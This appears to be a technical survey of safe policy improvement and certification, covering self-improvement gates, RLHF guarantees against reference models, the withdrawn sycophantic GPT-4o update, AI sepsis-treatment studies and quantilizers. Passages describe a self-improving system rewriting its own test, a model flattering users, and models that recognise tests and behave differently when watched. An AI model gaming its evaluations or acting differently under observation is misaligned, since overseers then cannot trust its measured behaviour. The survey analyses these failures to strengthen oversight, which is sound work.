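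The system has an error budget of δ for its whole lifetime. For example, test number k can have an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to at most δ however many tests there are. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025 and the tenth gets 0.00045. A test uses up its share of the budget even if the update fails it. The evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget must be out of the system's reach, because a system that could rewrite its own test could pass it without improving.

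Wu, Yin and colleagues had a system adjust the settings of a numerical integration routine over 40 rounds, and repeated the experiment 2,000 times with an error tolerance of 10⁻³. When changes only had to pass a quick check on eight examples, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that didn't help. With the full test, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the number of evaluations rose about ninefold. Testing each change at 5%, without a lifetime budget, also produced no such errors and used slightly fewer evaluations than the full test.

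Simulations of changes with known effects showed how much capability is lost by keeping to the lifetime budget. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs in which the larger improvements were worth 0.10 each.

| | Separate tests at 5% | Lifetime budget of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any useless or harmful change | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Runs with any harmful change | 0.05% | 0% |
| Improvements accepted per run | 1.30 | 0.32 |
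| Final performance | 0.121 | 0.031 |

The lifetime budget gave up about three-quarters of the gain, and the errors it prevented were almost all harmless. For an improvement of 0.10, the test's power was 28.7% at δ = 0.05 but only 4.6% by the tenth attempt. This low power is partly due to the choice of test, but even the best possible test with the same 512 observations would have had a power of only 14.6% on that attempt.

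Another experiment applied the method to an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy on the test pool by 11.9 percentage points, and the system accepted it. The system then trained a second candidate from the improved model, but rejected it because it corrected 401 of that model's errors and made 405 new ones. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a real model, but two attempts are too few to measure an error rate.

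Later work has mostly not tested such gates in practice. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds the Statistical Gödel Machine's test into a larger system and adds Chandak and colleagues' check for a changing environment. Sengupta ran the system on 52 software tasks but left out the statistical gate because it took too long. The other parts of the system raised the number of tasks solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs, but these gains are not evidence that the gate works. Sengupta also does not prove that the guarantees still hold when an agent's own changes affect the data and tests used to judge it.

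*Self-Harness* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which rejects an edit if the pass rate falls on either the tasks used to develop the edit or a held-out set. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The paper gives no failure probability for the rule and says that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger gate. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) lists verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying code as an open problem.

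### How long a series can continue

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves that some gates must eventually stop accepting improvements. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and let pₙ be the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. If the evidence for safe and unsafe changes overlaps, then

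pₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C depends on the overlap and β is below 1. For the total risk to stay finite, δₙ has to shrink. If it shrinks like 1/n², as in the Statistical Gödel Machine's schedule, β can be large enough for the sum of all the pₙ to be finite too. The gate then accepts only a finite number of safe changes, even if the system proposes them forever. The theorem covers any schedule that shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ with p above 1, but not some slower ones.

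Scrivens also gives a limit on the average number of acceptances from a finite number of proposals. Suppose the evidence for safe and unsafe changes follows two normal distributions, one standard deviation apart, and the total risk is 0.05. Even if every proposal is safe, the limit is only 0.7 acceptances in 20 proposals, 1.9 in 1,000 and 7.6 in a million.

One way around this limit is to prove that each change is safe. Scrivens's verifier uses a bound on how quickly a system's behaviour can change with its parameters, and accepts changes too small to cross a safety boundary. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted 35% of safe changes to an add-on with 147,456 parameters. That proof relied on an estimate of the bound, and a proof without the estimate worked only for up to 17,408 parameters. Proving that a change is safe also doesn't show that it is an improvement.

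Another way is to collect more evidence for each decision. The limit assumes equally strong evidence every time, but a larger sample separates good changes from bad ones more clearly. Under the schedule δ/(k(k + 1)), the millionth test needs only about ten times as much data as a single test at 5%, if the improvements stay the same size.

Improvements can't stay the same size forever, because returns have a maximum. A hospital whose policy starts with a return of 14 out of 20 can make at most six improvements of 1 point, or 60 of 0.1 points. Each of the smaller improvements takes about 100 times as much data to detect, and ten times as many are needed, so the same total gain takes about 1,000 times as much data.

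Cai and colleagues derive a similar ceiling for AI agents. Their rule requires an agent's gains on tasks it used to fail to outweigh any possible losses on tasks it used to pass. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can't certify further improvement once the average reward reaches

1 − (1 − Z) × c − e,

where Z is the share of tasks the agent fails, c is the average change that the rule permits on the other tasks, and e is the combined evaluation error. With Z = 0.05, c = 0.02 and e = 0.03, the ceiling is about 0.95. Measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest permitted ones, raises the ceiling. But the remaining gains keep shrinking as the agent approaches a perfect score, so certifying them can take more and more evaluations.

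## Certifying language models against a reference model

Developers who retrain a language model also want to know that the new version is no worse than the old one. The baseline is the *reference model*, usually one trained to follow instructions by imitating good answers. The state is the user's prompt, and the action is the whole response. The return is a score given by human raters or by a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which responses people will prefer. Training a language model to raise this score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

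Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, note that researchers usually treat this as a single-decision problem. There are then no later states to predict, and the main unknown is how good a response is.

### Old responses and fresh ones

A language model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities. The importance weight of a recorded response is therefore a product of hundreds of ratios.

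Suppose that at each token the reference model chooses between two equally likely continuations, and the new model picks a particular one 60% of the time. The average squared weight is then 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04 for one token, and 1.04^T for T tokens. If the weights are unrelated to the scores, roughly 1.04^T old responses are needed to give as much information as one fresh response.

| Tokens in the response | Old responses worth one fresh response |
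|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 2,600 |
| 500 | 330 million |

In this example, the new model's KL divergence from the reference is about 10 at 500 tokens, which is not extreme. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, measured a divergence of 9.2 after ordinary training on a summarisation task.

Developers can often avoid the problem by running the new model on test prompts and scoring its responses before any user sees them. A hospital can't do this, because it can't try out a treatment without treating someone. If both models answer the same n prompts, the 95% lower bound on the gain is approximately

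average difference in score − 1.645 × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose raters prefer the new model's response 55% of the time. With 1 point for each win and −1 for each loss, the average difference is 0.1, and about 610 prompts give an 80% chance of certifying an improvement. If the new model wins only 51% of the time, it takes about 15,500 prompts. The length of the responses makes no difference to these numbers.

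Such a certificate covers only the chosen score on the chosen kind of prompt. Real users may send other kinds of prompts, the score may not measure something important, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

### A held-out test for harmful responses

Chittepu and colleagues use the Seldonian design, which tests a single candidate on held-out data, to limit harmful responses. They first train a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harmfulness on human comparisons. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, then trains a candidate to be as helpful as possible, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, while keeping its average cost plus a safety margin below a threshold τ. The candidate then answers the held-out prompts and passes if the t-test's 1 − δ upper confidence bound on its average cost is at most τ.

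The margin used in training is larger than the one in the test, to make the candidate more likely to pass. It equals four times the t-test margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the test set.

The theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. It assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It also relies on the t-test's normality assumption, which can be removed by using Hoeffding's inequality instead if costs are bounded. The theorem doesn't cover helpfulness, and it compares the candidate with a fixed threshold instead of the reference model.

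In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 0.1, Chittepu and colleagues found no failures. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, but they all resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches bad ones. With one run at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the test, missed the two strictest.

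The threshold is a weak point because the human judgements don't determine what a cost of 0 means. The cost model learns only from judgements about which of two responses is more harmful, so adding 5 to every cost would leave its predictions unchanged. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. A developer could avoid the problem by testing the difference between the candidate's cost and the reference model's cost on the same prompts. Any constant would cancel, and the test would certify that the candidate is no more harmful than the reference model, as measured by the cost model.

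### Subtracting the reference model's score

The same problem affects training on preferences in general. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that

Pr[ people prefer response 1 to response 2 ] = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the true scores. If the scores differ by 1, people choose the better response 73% of the time, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Absolute pessimism makes little sense with such data, because without a limit on the scores, the data are consistent with arbitrarily low values for every response.

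*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore subtracts the reference's score. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, works as follows:

1. Find the reward model that best explains the recorded preferences.
2. Keep every reward model that explains them almost as well.
3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case value of (its own average score − the reference's average score) across these reward models.

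As in Cheng and colleagues' ATAC, subtracting the reference policy's own score gives it a score of zero under every reward model. If the set of models contains the true one, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the reference. The theorem guarantees this with probability at least 1 − δ, with no slack. Preference data make the subtraction necessary, whereas in ATAC it protects against badly chosen settings.

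The guarantee holds only if the class of reward models contains the true one and people choose according to the assumed formula. It also requires solving step 3 exactly, which is computationally hard in general. In practice, the developer also has to estimate the reference's average score from samples. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, this adds slack of about 1.7% of the score range, ignoring constants.

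Later methods are easier to run on language models, but their theorems are weaker as guarantees against the reference:

- *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, subtracting a baseline's score is equivalent to adding an imitation term to the training loss. The term rewards the new model for keeping the baseline's responses likely.
- Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, train the policy against a critic that gives its responses low scores relative to the reference's. Their theorem bounds the distance to the optimal policy. The reference can't be better than optimal, so the same bound limits any loss relative to the reference.
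- Xu and colleagues train a pessimistic reward model that gives low relative scores to the responses it would itself select from a large sample. Their theorem compares the result with any best-of-n policy that the data cover.

For a reference within that class, Xu and colleagues' bound still permits a loss of

(1 + e^R)² × √(6L) / (4√N),

where scores lie between −R and R, N is the number of comparisons, and L measures the complexity of the reward models. With N = 100,000 and a generous L of 10, the permitted loss is 0.085 when R = 1. When R = 5, it is about 137 on a scale only 10 points wide, so the certificate is empty. The exponential appears because people almost always choose the better of two very unequal responses, which reveals little about how large the gap is.

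The experiments are more encouraging. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise online posts, and used a larger language model to compare its summaries with human-written ones.

| Training method | Wins against human summaries | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 25.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary reward model, no penalty | 7.2% | 192.6 |
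| Pessimistic reward model, KL penalty | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic reward model, no penalty | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, training on the ordinary reward model made the summaries much worse than the reference model's. Pessimism prevented this even though the policy moved far from the reference. However, the resulting summaries were hardly better than those from ordinary training with a KL penalty. A KL penalty also limits the possible gain, as the earlier ceiling shows. Xu and colleagues report one win rate for each method, so the table doesn't show how often either safeguard fails.

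### Certificates from the reference model's own record

Some outcomes, such as whether an answer solved a customer's problem, are known only for responses that users have already received. When such an outcome is the one that matters, fresh outputs are not enough and the developer needs importance weights, but can restrict the new policy to keep them manageable.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, do this for best-of-N sampling, which shows the user the highest-scoring of N responses from the reference model. If no two responses have the same score and each individual response is rare, the weight of a recorded response is

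N × F^(N−1),

where F is the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score lower. For N = 4, a response that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9. The weight can never exceed N, however long the response is. At N = 256, about 128 recorded responses are worth one fresh response. The developer can estimate F by sampling more responses, so the method also works for commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

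When N is high, the selected responses can be ones that the score overrates. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the selected responses' scores kept rising with N while their accuracy peaked and then fell. Schweisthal and colleagues' safe rule computes a lower confidence bound on the gain for each N in a fixed list, adjusted for the number of values compared. It selects the N with the highest bound, or returns to the reference model if no bound is positive.

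As the data grow, the probability that this rule selects something worse than the reference falls to at most the chosen error level. The theorem gives no exact figure for a finite dataset. The guarantee doesn't require accurate reward predictions, because a doubly robust correction removes their bias. In a simulation with deliberately flawed predictions and N = 256, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time, while intervals from the predictions alone never did. These corrected intervals were almost nine times as wide as those at N = 8. On GSM8K, the safe rule made fewer harmful choices than a rule that selected the highest estimate.

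Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, allow any new policy but limit how far it can depart from a trusted one. Their method belongs to *conformal* statistics, which uses past cases to set a threshold that controls errors on the next case without a model of how the data arise. The deployed policy gives each response a probability proportional to

min( π_new, β × π_trusted ).

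Suppose the trusted model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With β = 2, the method caps the last probability at 0.2. It then rescales all three to add up to 1, giving 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

To choose β, the method starts from a very low value, where the deployed policy is the same as the trusted one, and raises it in steps. At each step it reweights the trusted policy's recorded losses to estimate the deployed policy's average loss, adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. It stops before this estimate exceeds the user's tolerance α. For example, if 5 of 99 recorded responses broke a rule, the estimate for the trusted policy is (5 + 1)/100 = 6%. With a tolerance below 6%, the method would keep the trusted policy.

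The theorem bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in β when one record is replaced. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.118. This is an average over all the datasets the user might have collected, so it has no separate failure probability. A procedure that produced a loss of 5% from half of all datasets and 15% from the other half would satisfy a bound of 10%.

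The theorem also assumes that the trusted policy's true loss is at most α, that the mix of prompts stays the same, and that the user can compute both policies' probabilities. The exact weights require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice. The guarantee is relative to the trusted policy only if the user sets α to that policy's own loss plus a slack.

In one test of the method, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a synthetic version of molecule design. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the constraints. The method limited this share, and tolerances above 0.6 led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A related method, tested on medical questions, removed doubtful claims from existing answers rather than certifying a new model.

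### Average gains that hide regressions

All of these certificates concern averages, which can rise while performance on some tasks falls. Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They compared the trained model with its starting model on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After DPO |
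|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 58.11 | 62.20 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 82.15 | 84.65 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 59.78 | 60.22 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.03 | 49.52 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 77.90 | 79.08 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.65 | 36.01 |
| Average | 60.10 | 61.95 |

The average rose by 1.85 points, but the model solved 48 fewer of the 1,319 mathematics problems. Ji and colleagues suggest that it lost some mathematical ability because the training data contained no mathematics problems. The model trained with their own method finally scored higher than the starting model on all six benchmarks, although its mathematics score also fell slightly after the first round.

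Satija and colleagues' rule for several rewards, which permits no loss beyond the slack on any of them, would address this but needs much more data. If we divide a total δ of 0.05 among six tests, and the two models are equally good and make independent errors, 1,319 problems can rule out only losses of more than about 4.6 points. Ruling out a loss of more than 1 point takes about 21 times as many.

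A model that improves on every benchmark can still leave some users worse off, just as a treatment that is better on average can harm some patients. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives a method for limiting the probability that a policy treats the next person and leaves them worse off than without treatment. The method covers yes-or-no outcomes and decisions about whether to treat. It has to work around the fact that nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment.

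For language models, developers can at least score both models' responses to the same prompt. In Chittepu and colleagues' comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the starting model's response to HC-RLHF's on 11 prompts for helpfulness and on 7 for harmlessness. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since a model would also sometimes lose to a copy of itself. Developers need several responses to each prompt to tell chance from a real regression.

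### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had tested the update in two ways that resemble the comparisons above. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results. None of its deployment evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

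More test data would not have solved this problem. A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the update, and the update might well have passed a certification test based on that score. A separate test for each objective would have helped only if someone had included sycophancy among the objectives.

The training signal had a similar flaw. OpenAI believed that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and certifying each one against the old model would not have certified the combination.

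OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early. However, it did not attach a failure probability or a maximum permitted loss to any of these measures.

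## Whether relative guarantees can reach beyond-human systems

A safe policy improvement certificate does not depend on how well people can do the task. The formula is the same whether the baseline is a team of doctors or last month's language model. In principle, a developer could use a series of certificates to improve an AI system past the human level, without needing anyone who could match its performance.

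### The case for a chain of certificates

Suppose people consider a first policy, π₀, acceptable, and the developer certifies each new policy against the one before it. If update k has a certified gain of g_k and a failure probability of δ_k, then

J(π_n) ≥ J(π₀) + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n,

with a total failure probability of at most δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_n. A permitted loss counts as a negative gain.

For example, suppose the hospital's doctors achieve a return of 14 and the best doctor in the world would achieve 17. Four updates, each with a certified gain of 1 and a failure probability of 0.0125, raise the guaranteed return to 18 with 95% confidence. The staff only have to count relapses; they don't have to be able to treat patients that well or understand why the new rule works.

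A series of relative guarantees could plausibly reach beyond-human systems, because learners can surpass the people who produced their data. The arithmetic is sound, although errors and slack add up over a long series. It is less clear that the premises behind each guarantee still hold when the system is better at the task than the people who supply its data and scores. In medicine, one research group has already used bounds of this kind to argue that a learned policy beats doctors.

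### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors raise blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to choose the doses. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston hospital and grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses into 25 actions. Each record covers up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, and ends with a reward of 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

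They built 500 models from different random parts of the data. Drawing on the work of Thomas and colleagues, they used importance weights and a bootstrap to estimate a 95% lower bound on the return of each model's best policy in held-out patients. They chose the policy with the highest bound, which was above the 95% upper bound for the doctors. In the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, the doctors' estimated return was 56.9 and the policy's was 84.5. Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. This figure was also an estimate from records, since the system had not treated anyone.

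Choosing the best of 500 bounds breaks the rule that a held-out test should have a single candidate. Even with a valid method, about 25 of the 500 bounds would be too high, and choosing the best one makes it more likely to be one of those. The second group of hospitals avoids this problem because only one policy was tested there.

But the estimate from the second group is hard to believe. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a patient who survives after a full record of 18 steps earns 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3. The AI's estimated return therefore implies almost no deaths, although 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. (Shorter records earn slightly more, which leaves room for a few deaths.)

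### Too few matching patients

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how such estimates go wrong. The paper shares three authors with the AI Clinician paper and examines a similar policy learned from the same Boston database. Out of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

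Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened version of their policy, which follows the AI's advice 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 24 actions. This gives every patient some weight, but not much. If the doctors were equally likely to choose either action, a single disagreement with the AI would leave a patient with about 1/2,400 of the weight that an agreement would.

A small matching group can also be biased. One estimator that Gottesman and colleagues tried gave its highest score to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Only untreated patients match this policy, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are less ill. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, point out that the same thing happened in the AI Clinician study, where a policy of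 giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 models.

Komorowski and colleagues' second argument was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the AI's advice. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses appears to agree with the doctors whose patients survived.

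Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They used different patients and shorter time steps than the original system did, so this is only indirect evidence about the original. The AI Clinician's developers replied that they had wanted to demonstrate a principle, not to offer a finished medical device. Their original paper had also called for clinical trials.

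### Causes that the records leave out

More records would reduce the error from small samples, but not the error from causes missing from the database. Importance weights correct for how differently the two policies choose given the same recorded state. If doctors also respond to an unrecorded factor that affects survival, the estimate stays wrong. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can show that a database contains every such factor. Only knowledge of the disease and of how doctors work can justify assuming that it does.

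*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) studies one such cause. When a patient is dying, doctors may stop trying to prolong life, withdraw vasopressors and provide only comfort. The data do not label this change of goal, so an algorithm may infer that the sickest patients need less treatment. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by excluding patients whose vasopressors stopped shortly before death.

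Ren and Liao trained two models and then changed the patients' recorded lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises. A model that closely imitated the doctors cut treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels, while a model designed to resist the problem steadily increased it, by about 10% in all. Yet the imitating model had the higher estimated return, 65.3 against 63.4. The test is limited because Ren and Liao designed the second model themselves and changed lactate while holding all other measurements fixed, which may describe patients who could not exist. But it shows that a model can score higher on a standard estimate while giving less treatment where guidelines call for more.

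### What later sepsis studies found

A larger 2025 study, OVISS, used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) review its results in *ABC’S of AI*. Based on the records of more than 14,000 patients, the study projected that following the learned policy would multiply the odds of death by 0.81, which would lower mortality from 30%, for example, to about 26%. In randomised trials, drugs of this type lowered the risk of death by only about 5%, which would lower the same 30% to 28.5%, and the trials don't rule out zero effect. The trials tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS concerned when to start it, so both results could be right. But Murray and colleagues calculate that the projected benefit could disappear if a single unrecorded factor were associated with both the treatment and the outcome by 46% each.

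Randomised trials can settle such questions, but so far they have tested only simpler rules. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, randomly assigned 1,000 patients either to less fluid and earlier vasopressors or to more fluid and later vasopressors. In both groups, the median patient spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the group given less fluid and 5.0% of the group given more. The trial assigned everyone in a group the same strategy, so the AI could still be right about which patients need less fluid and more vasopressor. But the result doesn't support the idea that a general shift in this direction saves many lives.

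*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS policy started vasopressin at a median main-vasopressor dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors started it at 0.37. The trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* compares thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, so it should show whether starting earlier helps.

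A system can also improve on the baseline on average while doing worse in the hardest cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared an AI system's advice with doctors' decisions for 6,928 patients. The advice was better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw the system's plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendations would have been right only 31.8% of the time. The doctors could correct much of the bad advice because they could still judge it, but they may not be able to judge advice from a system far more capable than they are.

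Researchers still evaluate new sepsis treatment systems mainly from patient records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) does report the effective sample size for each policy. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* entry lists a study of the AI Clinician running in real time, with the status "not yet recruiting". The records have not established that a learned policy beats the doctors, which would be the first link in a chain of certificates, even though sepsis should suit the argument for such a chain because survival is easy to measure.

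### Scores and strategies beyond human experience

Games and formal proofs have scores that stay accurate at any level of ability, because a game has a winner and a computer can check a proof. But research plans and legal advice lack an outcome as clear as survival, so their scores usually come from people, or from a model trained on people's judgements.

Suppose graders can check 90% of a system's answers, and give full marks to the rest because they sound convincing. An update raises accuracy by 2 points on the checkable answers and lowers it by 30 points on the rest. The measured score rises by 1.8 points, but true accuracy falls by 1.2. The update would qualify for a certificate based on the measured score, just as favourable test results led OpenAI to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update. As a system improves, the share of its work that people can't check is likely to grow.

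Coverage also becomes harder, because a system that outperforms people will sometimes do things nobody has done, and the records contain no evidence about the results. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors have used, and policies similar to the doctors' own. They expect such records to help clinicians imitate the best doctors at their best, not to reveal a superb treatment that nobody has tried.

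A developer can get around this by trying the new strategy, which is easy for a language model's answers. For actions with real consequences, the developer can try the strategy on a small share of cases and use the results to certify it for a larger share. Repeating this process can extend the guarantees to unfamiliar strategies, provided that each one can first be tested on a small, reversible scale. A new drug usually can be, but a plan to replace a country's payment system may not be.

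### Rare disasters

The concentration inequalities behind many certificates assume that returns lie within a known range. In the hospital example, the range is 0 to 20, so no single patient can outweigh thousands of others. But a powerful AI system might be able to do far more harm in one case than good in a normal one.

Suppose an AI agent scores between 0 and 1 on each task, and an update raises its average score by 0.01. But the new version also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of causing a disaster as bad as losing a million points. The expected loss from disasters is 100 points per task, 10,000 times the gain. Because the score can't fall below 0, however, disasters lower the measured average by at most 0.0001, so the update still passes a test that it scores no worse than the old version on average.

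The developer could extend the range of scores to include the disaster. Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 15 quadrillion test tasks to certify a gain of 0.01. Counting disasters directly takes less data. The gain outweighs the harm only if disasters happen less than once in 100 million tasks, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million test tasks without a disaster. Even this test is feasible only if it cannot cause real disasters and the developer knows what kind of disaster to look for.

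The failure probability δ has a related limitation, because it doesn't reflect how badly a policy violates the guarantee. A 5% risk of a slightly worse treatment rule may be acceptable because the hospital can return to the old one, but a 5% risk of an irreversible disaster would not be.

### Models that recognise tests

A certificate from fresh test runs depends on the system behaving the same way after release. It may not, even if the test prompts are a perfect sample of real ones, because the model may detect other signs of a test, such as fake files or an unusually tidy scenario. In 2026, AI developers and government testers reported that some recent models detect tests and behave differently when they do.

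For example, suppose a model scores 0.9 on average when it classifies a case as a test and 0.6 otherwise. It correctly identifies 80% of test cases and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests, so it averages 0.84 in testing and 0.63 in use. If the baseline scores 0.75 in both settings, a large enough test will certify a gain of nearly 0.09, even though the model scores 0.12 below the baseline in use. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since training that rewards good behaviour in recognisable tests could have the same effect.

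The most direct remedy is to measure performance in real use, for instance by giving the new model to a random 1% of users. This exposes those users to the risk that the test was supposed to rule out. It also doesn't show how the model will behave in rare situations that didn't come up in the trial.

### An acceptable first baseline

Even a perfect chain of certificates only guarantees that the last policy is as good as the first. If π₀ has a flaw that the score doesn't measure, every later policy can keep it. The score may also underweight a flaw as the system takes on more responsibility. For example, a model that ignores an instruction once in 1,000 tasks does little harm while it drafts emails but could do much more if it ran a company's computer network, yet the same error rate would satisfy a relative certificate in both roles.

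Someone therefore has to judge the first baseline by an absolute standard, and repeat that judgement when the system's role changes.

### Quantilizers

A developer who can't measure every harm can instead limit how far the system departs from a policy that people already trust. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method of this kind, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer avoids choosing the single action that scores highest. It works in three steps:

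1. Take a trusted base policy, such as a model of what people would do.
2. Rank its possible actions by estimated utility.
3. Pick at random from the best fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the base policy.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 1%. Each of these actions becomes 100 times as likely as under the base policy, and all other actions become impossible. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

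expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy.

The bound holds even for harms nobody has thought of, and the developer needs no data on how the new policy performs. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 10 million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 100,000.

But a smaller q raises this limit much faster than it raises performance. The table assumes that estimated utility is normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the base policy. It also assumes that true utility equals the estimate minus a hidden cost, which averages 0.01σ under the base policy. The last column is the gain minus the largest possible increase in hidden cost.

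| Fraction q | Gain in estimated utility | Limit on cost, relative to the base policy | Guaranteed change in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75σ | 10 times | +1.66σ |
| 0.03 | 2.27σ | 33 times | +1.94σ |
| 0.01 | 2.67σ | 100 times | +1.68σ |
| 0.001 | 3.37σ | 1,000 times | −6.62σ |

Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 0.7σ to the estimated gain but raises the cost limit tenfold. The quantilizer could then be much worse than the base policy. The best choice of q depends on the hidden cost, which the developer doesn't know.

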